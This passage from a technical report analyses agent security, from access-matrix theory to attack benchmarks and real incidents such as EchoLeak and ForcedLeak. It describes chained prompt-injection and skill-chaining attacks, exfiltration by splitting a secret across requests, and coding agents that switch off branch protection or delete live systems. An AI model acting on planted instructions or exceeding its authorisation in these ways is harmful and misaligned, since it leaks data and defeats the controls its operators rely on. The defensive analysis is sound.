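For access rights, this question is fifty years old. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represent a system as an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives Joe limited access to each:

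| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Commands change the matrix. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed list of basic operations that add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. The command Sam used to share Data adds "read" to Joe's cell if Sam owns the file. The model doesn't fix the order in which people run commands, so it is a reasonable model of an agent too.

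A command leaks a right when it adds that right to a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can leak it. Leaks are often intentional, as when Sam shares Data with Joe, but Sam needs to know whether the right could then spread to someone else without Sam's help.

Sometimes it is easy to tell whether a sequence of permitted commands can give someone a right they lack. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, describe a small system in which Alice owns a file but has no right to read it. The only command that grants "read" works only if the person granting it already has that right. Nobody does, so no sequence of commands can give it to anyone.

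But Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a right can leak. They showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A line of subjects represents the tape, rights represent the symbols, and each command makes one move. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

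Under some restrictions, the question becomes decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always answer it. Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that banning the removal of rights is not enough to make it decidable. Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* gives a fast algorithm for the Graham-Denning scheme, an early set of rules under which owners control who may use their files.

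| Restriction | Is the question decidable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands never remove anything | No |
| Each command performs one basic operation | Yes, but probably slow for large systems |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but probably slow for large systems |
| The system follows the Graham-Denning scheme | Yes, in time that grows with the cube of the system's size |

The one-operation case is too limited for most real systems. Creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations, and doing the same with an agent would too. Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the original proof of how hard the one-operation case is. They corrected it without changing the result, and the general result still holds.

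The general result means that nobody can write a checker that correctly determines, for every agent platform and set of permissions, whether a right can leak. It may still be possible to prove a particular platform safe. Harrison and colleagues make this point and add that real computers can hold only a finite number of objects, which makes the question decidable but not easy.

Li and Tripunitara go further and call it a "myth" that the question is undecidable wherever owners control sharing. In the Graham-Denning scheme, a right can carry a flag that lets its holder pass it on, much like the "Can use + share" permission for connections in Microsoft's Power Platform. The resemblance is encouraging but doesn't show that the algorithm would work for Copilot Studio. Someone would first have to list every way the platform lets people and agents change access, including by linking agents and reusing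 connections.

Li and Tripunitara also correct the original paper's suggestion to delete trusted people from the matrix before testing for leaks. Harrison and colleagues suggest this because an owner can always choose to share, but a trusted person who never starts a harmful change may still serve as an intermediary for one. The administrator whose agent reads a planted ticket is such an intermediary, so an analysis that left the administrator out would miss the attack.

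The matrix also covers only some of the risk. It can represent an authority chain and can treat some data flows as temporary rights to read, but it cannot represent the total of forty refunds, a salary worked out by subtraction or a contract that nobody approved. A company could therefore prove that no right leaks on its platform and still be exposed to most of the chains described above.

*SoK* (2025), a paper on trust and authorisation in agents, proves that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary agent will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. This matters to a company that hopes to certify an agent by inspecting it before use, but less where other software enforces the permissions, because that software can refuse a forbidden call without anyone having predicted it. Such enforcement does not stop action chains, however, because every action in them is permitted.

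### Programs that pool their permissions

Separate programs can form a chain even if each would be harmless alone. Ji and colleagues describe two colluding Android apps, one that can read Gmail credentials and one that has internet access. The first passes the credentials to the second, which sends them out. Neither app alone has all the authority the attack needs, whereas a confused deputy does.

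Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts the same idea in its smallest form. Suppose a forbidden result f requires two capabilities, u₁ and u₂. If cl(A) is everything that can be reached from a set of capabilities A, then:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

An agent with only capability u₁ passes a safety review, and so does one with only u₂, but together they can reach the forbidden result f. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades.

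A company can't solve the problem by banning tasks that combine capabilities, because useful work depends on such combinations. Spera examined 900 recorded tool-using tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several other capabilities at once. These were ordinary dependencies, not violations, so a reviewer would have to distinguish harmful combinations from useful ones about that often.

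Collusion on a phone requires two apps, but a single agent may already hold both permissions, as the supplier agent does with its ledger and mail tools. If separate agents hold the permissions, the platform may connect them, as ServiceNow did by grouping the agents on a channel into one team. According to Ji and colleagues, security frameworks that enforce fixed rules on agents often cover only individual interactions between an agent and a tool, so they would not detect either arrangement.

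### Separation of duties

Companies had rules about sequences of actions long before they had AI agents. *Commercial Security* summarises the work of Clark and Wilson, who argue that accurate records matter more than secrecy in most commercial systems. One important protection is separation of duties, which can apply to sequences of functions as well as single ones. Fraud then requires at least two people to cooperate, and a second person can catch an honest mistake.

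In the simplest form of separation of duties, clerks enter invoices and managers approve them. A check on each action can enforce this using only the person's role. A dynamic version lets the same employee do both jobs but never approve an invoice they entered themselves. Because the employee has the same rights for every invoice, the check must also use a record of who entered it. Nash and Poland describe a dynamic policy from commercial practice that systems could enforce efficiently, but not with mechanisms based on the US government's TCSEC security criteria alone. Rules that depend on earlier actions are therefore an established idea.

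Agents can defeat a rule that different people must enter and approve an invoice, because they can obscure who did what. When an agent uses its maker's credentials, one clerk can appear in the records as two people. An agent with its own identity can cause the opposite problem. If one colleague enters an invoice through it and another approves the invoice the same way, the finance system may record a single account for both steps. A strict check would then refuse a legitimate approval. If an administrator exempts the agent so that work can continue, anyone who can use it may be able to both enter and approve the same invoice.

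With end-user credentials, the records name the right people, but separation of duties also depends on those people judging independently. If both colleagues ask the same agent whether an invoice is sound, text planted in the invoice could mislead the agent both times. The records would show two people, even though both had relied on the same bad advice.

### Why agents make chains more likely

An employee with the administrator's rights could also mail out the ledger or split one large refund into forty. Companies have always faced that risk, and some of their controls against it apply to agents too. Unlike an agent, an employee can recognise that a sequence of actions has gone wrong and may face consequences for continuing. Conventional software also lacks that judgement, but its developers usually decide the order of its actions in advance, so a reviewer can examine that order before the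 program runs.

An agent chooses the order of its tool calls as it works. With ten tools, there are one million possible sequences of six calls, before counting the different values each call could contain. Most of these sequences make no sense, but planted text can steer an agent towards a harmful one. A reviewer could reasonably examine all 90 ordered pairs of different tools, and OpenAI recommends testing combinations such as access to sensitive data with the ability to send it outside. Checking pairs would catch the combination of the ledger and the mail tool, but not forty uses of one refund tool or a result that needs three tools together.

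Agents also connect systems that different people govern. Surapani and colleagues warn that agents may combine tools across organisational, data and trust boundaries. In Obsidian Security's example, one team may control which regions can see customer records in Salesforce, while another controls who can open a SharePoint site. Both teams may have set their permissions correctly, but an agent that reads the records and posts a summary on the site creates a route between the two systems that neither team approved.

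Obsidian attributes this chain to maker credentials, but they are only part of the cause. If the agent used end-user credentials, someone in a restricted region couldn't use it to read the records. But a colleague in an unrestricted region could still ask for the same summary, and the agent could post it on the same site, where the person in the restricted region could read it.

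## How often do chained attacks succeed in tests and on real products?

Even if permissions allow every step of a chain, the model may refuse to take one. Researchers test this by attacking agents that use simulated tools and recording the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. In two tests from September and October 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 2% to 84%.

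### Two recent tests with very different results

The low figure comes from *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models in conversations averaging 14.7 turns. The settings included finance and enterprise workspaces. A second model played the user and adapted each request to the agent's last reply. In one example, the user first asks for a summary of an internal sales report. The user may later ask for customer-level records, claim that a manager has approved, or ask the agent to send the data outside the company.

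GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unsafe action in 2% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so in 41%. Opus needlessly refused 17% of legitimate tasks, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Asif and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, report much higher rates. They attacked agents through skills, which are reusable packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. People share skills in public collections, so an attacker can publish malicious ones there. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some files and says to keep the originals:

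1. One malicious skill has the agent write a progress note. The note correctly records that the summary is finished, but it also states that an original file is approved for cleanup.
2. A later skill tells the agent to act on the note, and the agent deletes the file.

Tests of this kind of attack covered 115 combinations of task and attack goal per model. The goals were to send data out, run a remote script, delete a file or falsify the agent's output.

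| Model | Successful attacks out of 115 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93 | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87 | 75.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84 | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83 | 72.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 68 | 59.1% |

The attacks succeeded mainly because they were split between skills. On GPT-5.4, the success rate fell from 84.3% to 17.4% when the researchers merged the workflow into one skill, and to 3.5% when they injected the instruction directly. The attacks changed GPT-5.4's score on the checks for the user's own task by an average of only 2.6 percentage points, so someone who looked only at the summary would probably notice nothing wrong.

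The false approval resembles the relabelled text in the coding-agent tests, where a reviewer accepted a planted claim of consent. Dong and colleagues show why an agent can't solve this by reading the note more carefully. Let FA be the probability that it allows a forbidden action, and FD the probability that it refuses a permitted one. If it decides from the note and its immediate context alone, then

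FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV.

The total variation distance (TV) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much that information differs between cases where the user permitted the action and cases where the user forbade it. If the attacker makes the two kinds of case look identical, TV is 0, and the agent can avoid all wrongful deletions only by also refusing all legitimate ones.

The agent can escape this limit by going back to the user's original request. Instructing GPT-5.4 to do so lowered the attack success rate to 59.1%. But on tasks with no attack, the instruction also lowered the share of tests passed from 86.7% to 56.3%.

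These attackers had considerable advantages because they knew the topic of the user's task and which files and skills the agent would start with, and they refined each chain in trial runs. A model's rate in one test is also a poor predictor of its rate in another. GPT-5.4 was the most vulnerable model in the table above, but in *CompoSkill* (2026), another test of chained skills, it assembled fewer harmful chains than DeepSeek-V4.

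### How STAC builds a chain

In the best-known test of tool chaining, the attacker is the person using the agent. In one example, the attacker asks the agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because a compressed copy exists, and later to delete all compressed files. Each request seems routine, but together they leave no copy of the document.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, automated the construction of such attacks:

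1. GPT-4.1 plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last is harmless.
2. GPT-4.1 runs each call in the simulated environment and repairs any that fail.
3. Another model, Qwen3-32B, writes an innocent-sounding request for each call except the last. These requests and their results form a ready-made conversation history.
4. The researchers give that history to the agent under test. GPT-4.1, playing the user, then tries to get the agent to make the final call, with up to three attempts.
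5. GPT-4.1 judges whether the attack reached its goal.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested an extended version of this method on newer models, with up to 20 turns per attack. It also tested attacks that tried to persuade the agent to do the whole harmful task, and attacks that planted text in its tools' results to make it do a harmful task.

| Model | Task split into harmless-looking calls | Persuasion to do the whole task | Planted text |
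|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 27.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 59.8% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 46.2% | 43.1% |

Claude resisted every attack that used planted text, but some chained attacks succeeded against it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its safeguards detect a harmful task when it is presented whole, but not when it is split into a series of ordinary tool calls.

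The original STAC test covered 483 cases and eight models, all of which are now old. The average success rate was 80.0% after one attempt at the final call and 91.2% after three. GPT-4.1 reached 93.4%. Magistral Small had the lowest rate, 77.8%, but Li and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability, since it rarely refused.

Chaining explains only part of that success, because the older models would often carry out a harmful goal given in a single prompt. On 390 of the cases, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single prompt with the same goal succeeded 72.8% of the time.

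The set-up also favoured the attacker, who knew the agent's tools and data in advance. The researchers supplied the earlier steps as history, so the tested agent had not chosen to take them. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could fake such a history after taking over an account, but an outsider usually could not. They also tried the method on real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to discover the data through tool calls. GPT-4.1 completed 35.5% of these attacks, compared with 12.5% when the attacker improvised without a prepared chain. This comparison covered only 32 tasks, but its results are probably closer to what an outsider could achieve.

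BLINDSPOT gives another reason not to treat 91.2% as a general rate. Llama-3.3-70B had an unsafe completion rate of 7% in BLINDSPOT, but STAC attacks succeeded against it 94.0% of the time. Since the model was the same, the gap must come from differences in the attacks, the tasks and the scoring.

The model's refusal matters most when the agent runs on maker credentials and the user could not delete the files directly. If no other check blocks the deletion, the refusal is the only protection, and these tests show how easily a patient user can get around it.

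### What a defensive prompt changed

Li and colleagues added a safety instruction to the agent's standing prompt, telling it to consider the whole conversation before each tool call, weigh the likely harms against the benefits, and refuse if the harms were greater. On GPT-4.1, this cut the attack success rate at the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%. But after two more attempts the rate rose to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% for an undefended agent. Safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments worked better, with a final rate of 78.1%.

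Giving the attacking model the exact text of the defensive prompt lowered its final success rate from 86.7% to 79.5%. The rate fell because the attacker began trying to get around the defence with arguments, such as presenting a request as hypothetical, and these gave the agent more signs of an attack. The attacks worked best when the last request seemed to follow from the ones before it.

A separate monitor can be much better at stopping chained attacks than an instruction to the agent. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a monitor that keeps its own security notes on the whole conversation. It cut STAC's success rate from 100% to 8.3%.

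### A leak that the user does not see

An attacker who cannot talk to the agent can still start a chain with a web page. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an agent that automatically fetches a preview of any page its user mentions. When the user asks for a summary, the page's title, description, body or links contain instructions to make a web request first and include a secret from the agent's working context in the address. The attack requires only that the agent be allowed to read pages and make web requests.

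The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user gave no sign of the attack. The agent never contacted that server in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

In half of the 480 runs, the planted text told the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each one separately. In this kind of attack, called an accumulation chain, each request carries a few characters that could pass for routine technical data. Splitting made the attack less reliable, with the agent contacting the attacker's server in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when it sent the secret whole. But it also made the leak harder to spot, as the share of runs in which the first request exposed sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%.

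That second drop may be less certain than it looks. Lan and colleagues report 15.8% for the first three requests together, but under their own definition this figure can't be lower than the one for the first request alone. They also tested their leak filters only on secrets sent whole. Splitting a secret across requests would probably defeat a filter that searches each request for a complete key, but they did not show that it does.

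The test also used a single small model, qwen2.5:7b, and gave it the secret directly. Lan and colleagues suggest that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. In AgentLAB, planted text had a 0% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is evidence against this as a general rule, although Jiang and colleagues used different attacks. The finding that a harmless answer can accompany a leak depends less on the model, because the answer and the web request are separate outputs.

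### Chains across business applications

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests agents in conditions closer to those on an enterprise platform. The researchers, who work for the software vendor StackOne, built mock versions of 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to update a customer's Salesforce record and email a summary to the account owner. A planted note in the record gives a new address for summaries, and the agent sends the summary there.

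Across 215 scenarios, attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 64% and 73% against three versions of GPT-5.4, and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. Another 50 scenarios used text in one application to cause a change in another. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, 68% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 79.5% in the main set, so moving between applications gave it little protection.

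Dingeto and Leeney say their main rates are upper bounds. They kept only scenarios in which an attack on Haiku had already at least partly succeeded, allowed up to five attempts, and counted partial successes. The ranking of the models is more informative than the rates. Sonnet's large lead over Haiku, a model from the same company, suggests that training can make a considerable difference.

The more recent *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026) tested phone agents rather than an enterprise platform. A malicious app obtained private data from other apps through the user's agent in 94.4% of 14,650 trials. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model, but each of the three kinds of attack still succeeded against it more than 80% of the time.

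### Overstepping without an attacker

An agent can also exceed what the user authorised while trying to do its job well. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), this happened in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Setting the models to reason more made almost no difference to the rate.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found higher rates, 43% to 61%, among the models best at completing tasks. In one of their examples, a user asks for a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but it also reads the customer's private history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The tools permit both steps, though the task requires neither.

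The higher rates are partly due to the test's design, which deliberately included a tempting shortcut in every task. Cao and colleagues describe it as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without overstepping, so the shortcuts were usually unnecessary. Models that overstepped less also tended to complete fewer tasks. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs and completed only 27% of its tasks.

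### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

All these rates come from tests of selected models against selected attacks, mostly with simulated tools. They do not measure how likely a particular company is to be attacked or how likely its other defences are to fail. Successful attacks on real products prove that a chain can work on software that companies use, but one success does not show how often other attacks would succeed.

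The Now Assist attack was a chain of this kind. Two others, EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot and ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce, let outsiders extract company data through a series of ordinary permissions.

| Link in the chain | Permission used in EchoLeak | Permission used in ForcedLeak |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text enters the company | Anyone can email an employee | Anyone can fill in a public sales enquiry form |
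| The agent reads the text | Copilot may use email as material for its answers | Agentforce may read an enquiry when staff ask about it |
| The agent collects other data | Copilot may read the organisation's content | Agentforce may read customer records |
| The data leaves | Copilot's output can trigger a request to an outside server | Agentforce may load an image from an approved web domain |

The security firm Aim Security discovered the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both records list the attack as requiring no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and said it knew of no customers attacked through it.

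*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data was sent out only if the user clicked the link. Researchers found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. EchoLeak later took the same route from email to company data without needing a click, so fixing the first chain had not removed the underlying combination of permissions.

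Noma Security found the ForcedLeak flaw and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. It affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns enquiries from a website form into sales records (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker hid instructions in the form's description field, and the agent followed them when an employee later asked about the enquiry. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports a severity score of 9.1, later revised to 9.4.

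The last step of the attack used an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's list of domains to which Agentforce could send requests. Noma's researchers bought the domain for about $5, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*. The agent then put customer data into a request for an image on that domain. A list of approved domains blocked every attempted leak in the *Silent Egress* test, but the attacker's server in that test was not on the list.

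Salesforce recovered the domain and, by 8 September 2025, had begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes the same two measures. Both block this route for taking data out, but neither stops the agent from treating text in a form as an instruction. An agent that could also send email might still leak the data that way.

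Salesforce found no evidence of abuse, according to a blog post by the vendor Rankiteo that summarises a report by The Register, but Salesforce could have missed abuse it had no way to detect. Victims might also miss ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the company's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

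## How common are these problems, and what harm is on record?

There is no public evidence that ShadowLeak harmed a real victim, and the same is true of most of the attacks described so far. Judging how serious these problems are requires separating three kinds of evidence. A risky configuration is a setting that could let something go wrong, such as a ledger tool that runs on its maker's credentials. A demonstrated attack shows that someone, usually a researcher in a test environment, can exploit a weakness. Harm means that a company lost data, money or a working system. Most of the published figures concern configurations or risky behaviour, and they come largely from companies that sell protection against them.

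### Ten misconfigurations in Copilot Studio

In February 2026 Microsoft listed ten common mistakes that its security researchers had observed in organisations' agents.

| Misconfiguration | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The maker shares the agent with the whole organisation or other broad groups | People with no need for the agent can use its tools |
| The agent does not require a sign-in | Anyone with the link can use it |
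| The agent makes direct web requests with risky settings | The requests bypass the checks that connectors apply |
| The agent can email outside addresses, or the model chooses the recipient | Planted text can make the agent send out internal data |
| Agents, tools or connections lie unused | Old access stays open and nobody watches it |
| Tools run on maker credentials | Every user acts with the maker's permissions |
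| The maker writes passwords or keys into the agent | Anyone who can view the agent's definition may be able to copy them |
| The agent has tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside software | The tools may open routes that nobody documented |
| The model chooses its own steps but has no instructions | The agent may drift from its purpose |
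| The agent has no active owner | Nobody maintains it or answers for it |

These mistakes are more dangerous in combination. Microsoft describes a hypothetical help-desk agent whose maker connects it to a company database through MCP and decides that it doesn't need a sign-in. Microsoft says this one agent has more than half of the ten problems. The example illustrates how mistakes accumulate, but it doesn't show how common they are.

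Microsoft says it sees such choices "repeatedly", but does not say how many agents or customers it examined, or what share had each problem. The list is still good evidence that all ten problems occur in real companies, because Microsoft runs the product and can observe its use. Microsoft has a commercial interest in overstating the problems, because the post promotes its Defender security tools, and in understating them, because the agents were built with its own software.

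A company can count its own cases with the searches Microsoft supplies, but it then has to work out which results are actual problems. The MCP search appears to return every agent with an MCP tool, including those that work as intended. A search for maker credentials will return low-risk tools, such as weather lookups, along with sensitive ones, such as payroll tools.

### Figures from surveys and security products

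Four other sources do give numbers. BeyondTrust (2026) reports how fast the number of agents is growing, and Obsidian Security reports how many have excessive permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports survey results. Zorz (2026), in *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker*, reports data that Pluto Security collected from the organisations it monitors.

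| Figure | Sample | Method | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in companies grew 466.7% in a year (BeyondTrust) | Users of its own product, number not given | Unpublished | Sells the product that produced the data |
| 90% of agents have excessive permissions (Obsidian Security) | Not given | Unpublished | Sells software that finds and blocks excessive access |
| 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions (Cloud Security Alliance) | 445 IT and security professionals | Online survey in September and November 2025 | Zenity, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questions |
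| 55% of risky findings were tool misuse (Pluto Security) | 74,037 findings from September and October 2026, number of organisations not given | Automated ratings, with no error rate given | Sells agent security |

BeyondTrust's figure of 466.7% growth is hard to interpret because the company does not give the starting number of agents. Growth of that size means the number became about 5.7 times as large, which could be a rise from 3 to 17 or from 3,000 to 17,000. BeyondTrust also does not say whether it compared the same companies in both years, or whether its product had become better at recognising agents. *BeyondTrust warns of 467% rise in enterprise AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) repeats the figure without describing the sample or method.

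Growth in the number of agents is also a poor measure of risk, because a thousand new agents running on end-user credentials give nobody new access. More relevantly, BeyondTrust claims that agents in "many environments" had privileges comparable to those of human administrators, but it gives no count.

Obsidian Security used the 90% figure before its May 2026 article, in a press release for a product launch. In it, chief executive Hasan Imam said that 90% of agents "are over-permissioned". Neither document defines the term, so an agent might qualify because it can read the entire payroll or because it has one permission it never uses. The press release also quotes another executive, who said that agents in customer deployments typically had ten times the permissions they needed. The 90% may come from the same customers, but Obsidian does not say so.

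Obsidian's later article says the figure "stays that high" because of maker credentials. Obsidian publishes no breakdown by credential type to support this, and the claim partly depends on its mistaken statement that connectors use maker credentials by default. Obsidian has probably repeated an old number, since a new measurement would be unlikely to come out at exactly 90% again if agents were multiplying anywhere near as fast as BeyondTrust reports.

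The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, describes its survey method best. It found that 53% of respondents had agents that had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Another 8% said their agents never exceeded their permissions. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, said that violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently counting everyone outside that 8%, but this contradicts the 53% figure. The remaining 39% may not have known, or may have answered the two questions differently.

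The survey counts organisations, so a company where one agent in a thousand overstepped counts the same as one where every agent did. It also depends on what respondents noticed, and 44% had little or no confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents. The announcement does not define "incident" or report what any incident cost, so the 47% could include anything from a blocked request to a serious theft.

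The closest thing to a prevalence figure for action chaining covers only the abilities it combines. The security vendor Reco found that 62% of agents can run commands, open files and send data over a network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight*. The quoted passage describes ready-made tools that agents load, so the figure may refer to downloadable packages rather than working agents in companies. Either way, having all three abilities makes a data leak possible but does not mean that one occurred.

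### Risky behaviour without an attacker

Pluto's data covers what agents did as well as what they could do. In one case, a developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's protection rules blocked the merge. The agent switched the protection off, merged the change and switched the protection back on. This is an authority chain, like the onboarding agent's brief membership of the payroll group. The project's settings ended up as they had been, and Pluto found the case in the agent's conversation log.

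Pluto classed 55% of the findings it rated as medium risk or higher as tool misuse, in which an agent uses tools it legitimately has in a way that endangers data or systems. Prompt injection that hijacked an agent's goal made up less than 1% of those findings. By Pluto's automated ratings, 10.2% of coding sessions in September reached medium risk or higher, as did 10.6% of sessions that produced an automation or an agent and 3.2% of sessions that produced something else, such as documents.

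Prompt injection's low share of the findings is consistent with most problems starting without an attacker, but it is weaker evidence that attacks are rare. One per cent of the 74,037 findings is about 740. A detector can also miss planted text that reads like ordinary content, as Copilot Studio's filter did in Pluto's tests. If the agent then misused a tool, Pluto might have recorded the misuse but not the injection that caused it.

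In Pluto's data, 94% of organisations with heavy agent use had at least one session with permission prompts off, which let the agent run commands without asking. Heavy use means at least 1,000 sessions a month that report a permission setting. If only 0.3% of sessions ran without prompts, and each was independent of the others, an organisation with 1,000 sessions would have about a 95% chance of at least one. The 94% figure is therefore compatible with both very careful and careless use.

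Pluto also found that an agent had deleted a folder and everything in it on 47% of the machines where Pluto raised a critical alert. The figure excludes machines without such an alert, and deleting a folder of temporary files can be routine. Pluto's researchers treat these results as pattern matches that they have not confirmed as attacks.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to Salesforce and other systems through OAuth, a standard that lets an application access an account with a token instead of the account's password. In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens to take data from many of those customers. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe what the attackers did in Salesforce, and CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security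 incident started with undetected GitHub access* relays Salesloft's later account of how they got the tokens:

1. From as early as March, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Over several months they downloaded material and added a guest user.
2. They reached Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services and took the tokens for its customers' connections.
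3. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems.
4. They searched the exported data for passwords and keys to further systems.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. CyberScoop puts the number that lost data in the hundreds. Salesloft at first said that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google then found that the attackers had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

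The attackers used an AI agent's access to do harm on a large scale, but the model played no known part. They did not need to interact with Drift at all. As in the AgentCore attacks, whoever held the credential could use everything it allowed, regardless of what the agent's tools were for. A conventional program with the same stored tokens would have been just as useful to them. The case therefore supports concern about long-lasting credentials that one supplier holds for many companies, but it is weak evidence about prompt injection or confused deputies.

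Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered its GitHub account or got from there to the tokens. Investigators had better evidence inside Salesforce, where the attackers deleted records of their queries but the underlying logs survived. Larsen and colleagues could list the network addresses the attackers used and the names their software used to identify itself, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". An employee who got the same records by asking an agent for them would not have left these signs.

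### Amazon's Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Amazon published a rebuttal. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
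|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment | User error, specifically misconfigured access controls |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | One cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Safeguards | Kiro had the operator's permissions, and nobody else had to approve its changes | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and users configure what it may do |
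| Other incidents | A second outage involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected Amazon Web Services |

The Decoder also quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". This does not rule out a smaller internal problem.

The two accounts of the December incident can both be true, though Amazon's rebuttal suggests more of a conflict. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper reported that Kiro worked with the operator's permissions. In the notation used earlier, the agent was limited to T ∩ U, but U was larger than the company had intended, and using end-user credentials does not protect against that.

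The disagreement is over whether the agent's choice counts as a cause. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and calls the involvement of AI a coincidence. A person with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but having the permissions does not explain why anyone would use them that way. Amazon's rebuttal does not address the report that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. An engineer might have chosen a less drastic repair or made the same mistake.

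Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder finds this hard to square with simple user error, although a second reviewer is a sensible response to human mistakes too. The requirement also restores the separation of duties that, according to the Financial Times, would normally have applied.

### Agents that exceed their task

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop meant the automation couldn't distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent erased the live system, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev eventually restored the data with help from Amazon's support staff, and blamed himself for letting the agent both make and carry out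 the changes.

More serious cases came to light in summer 2026. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several in which models went beyond the limits of a test:

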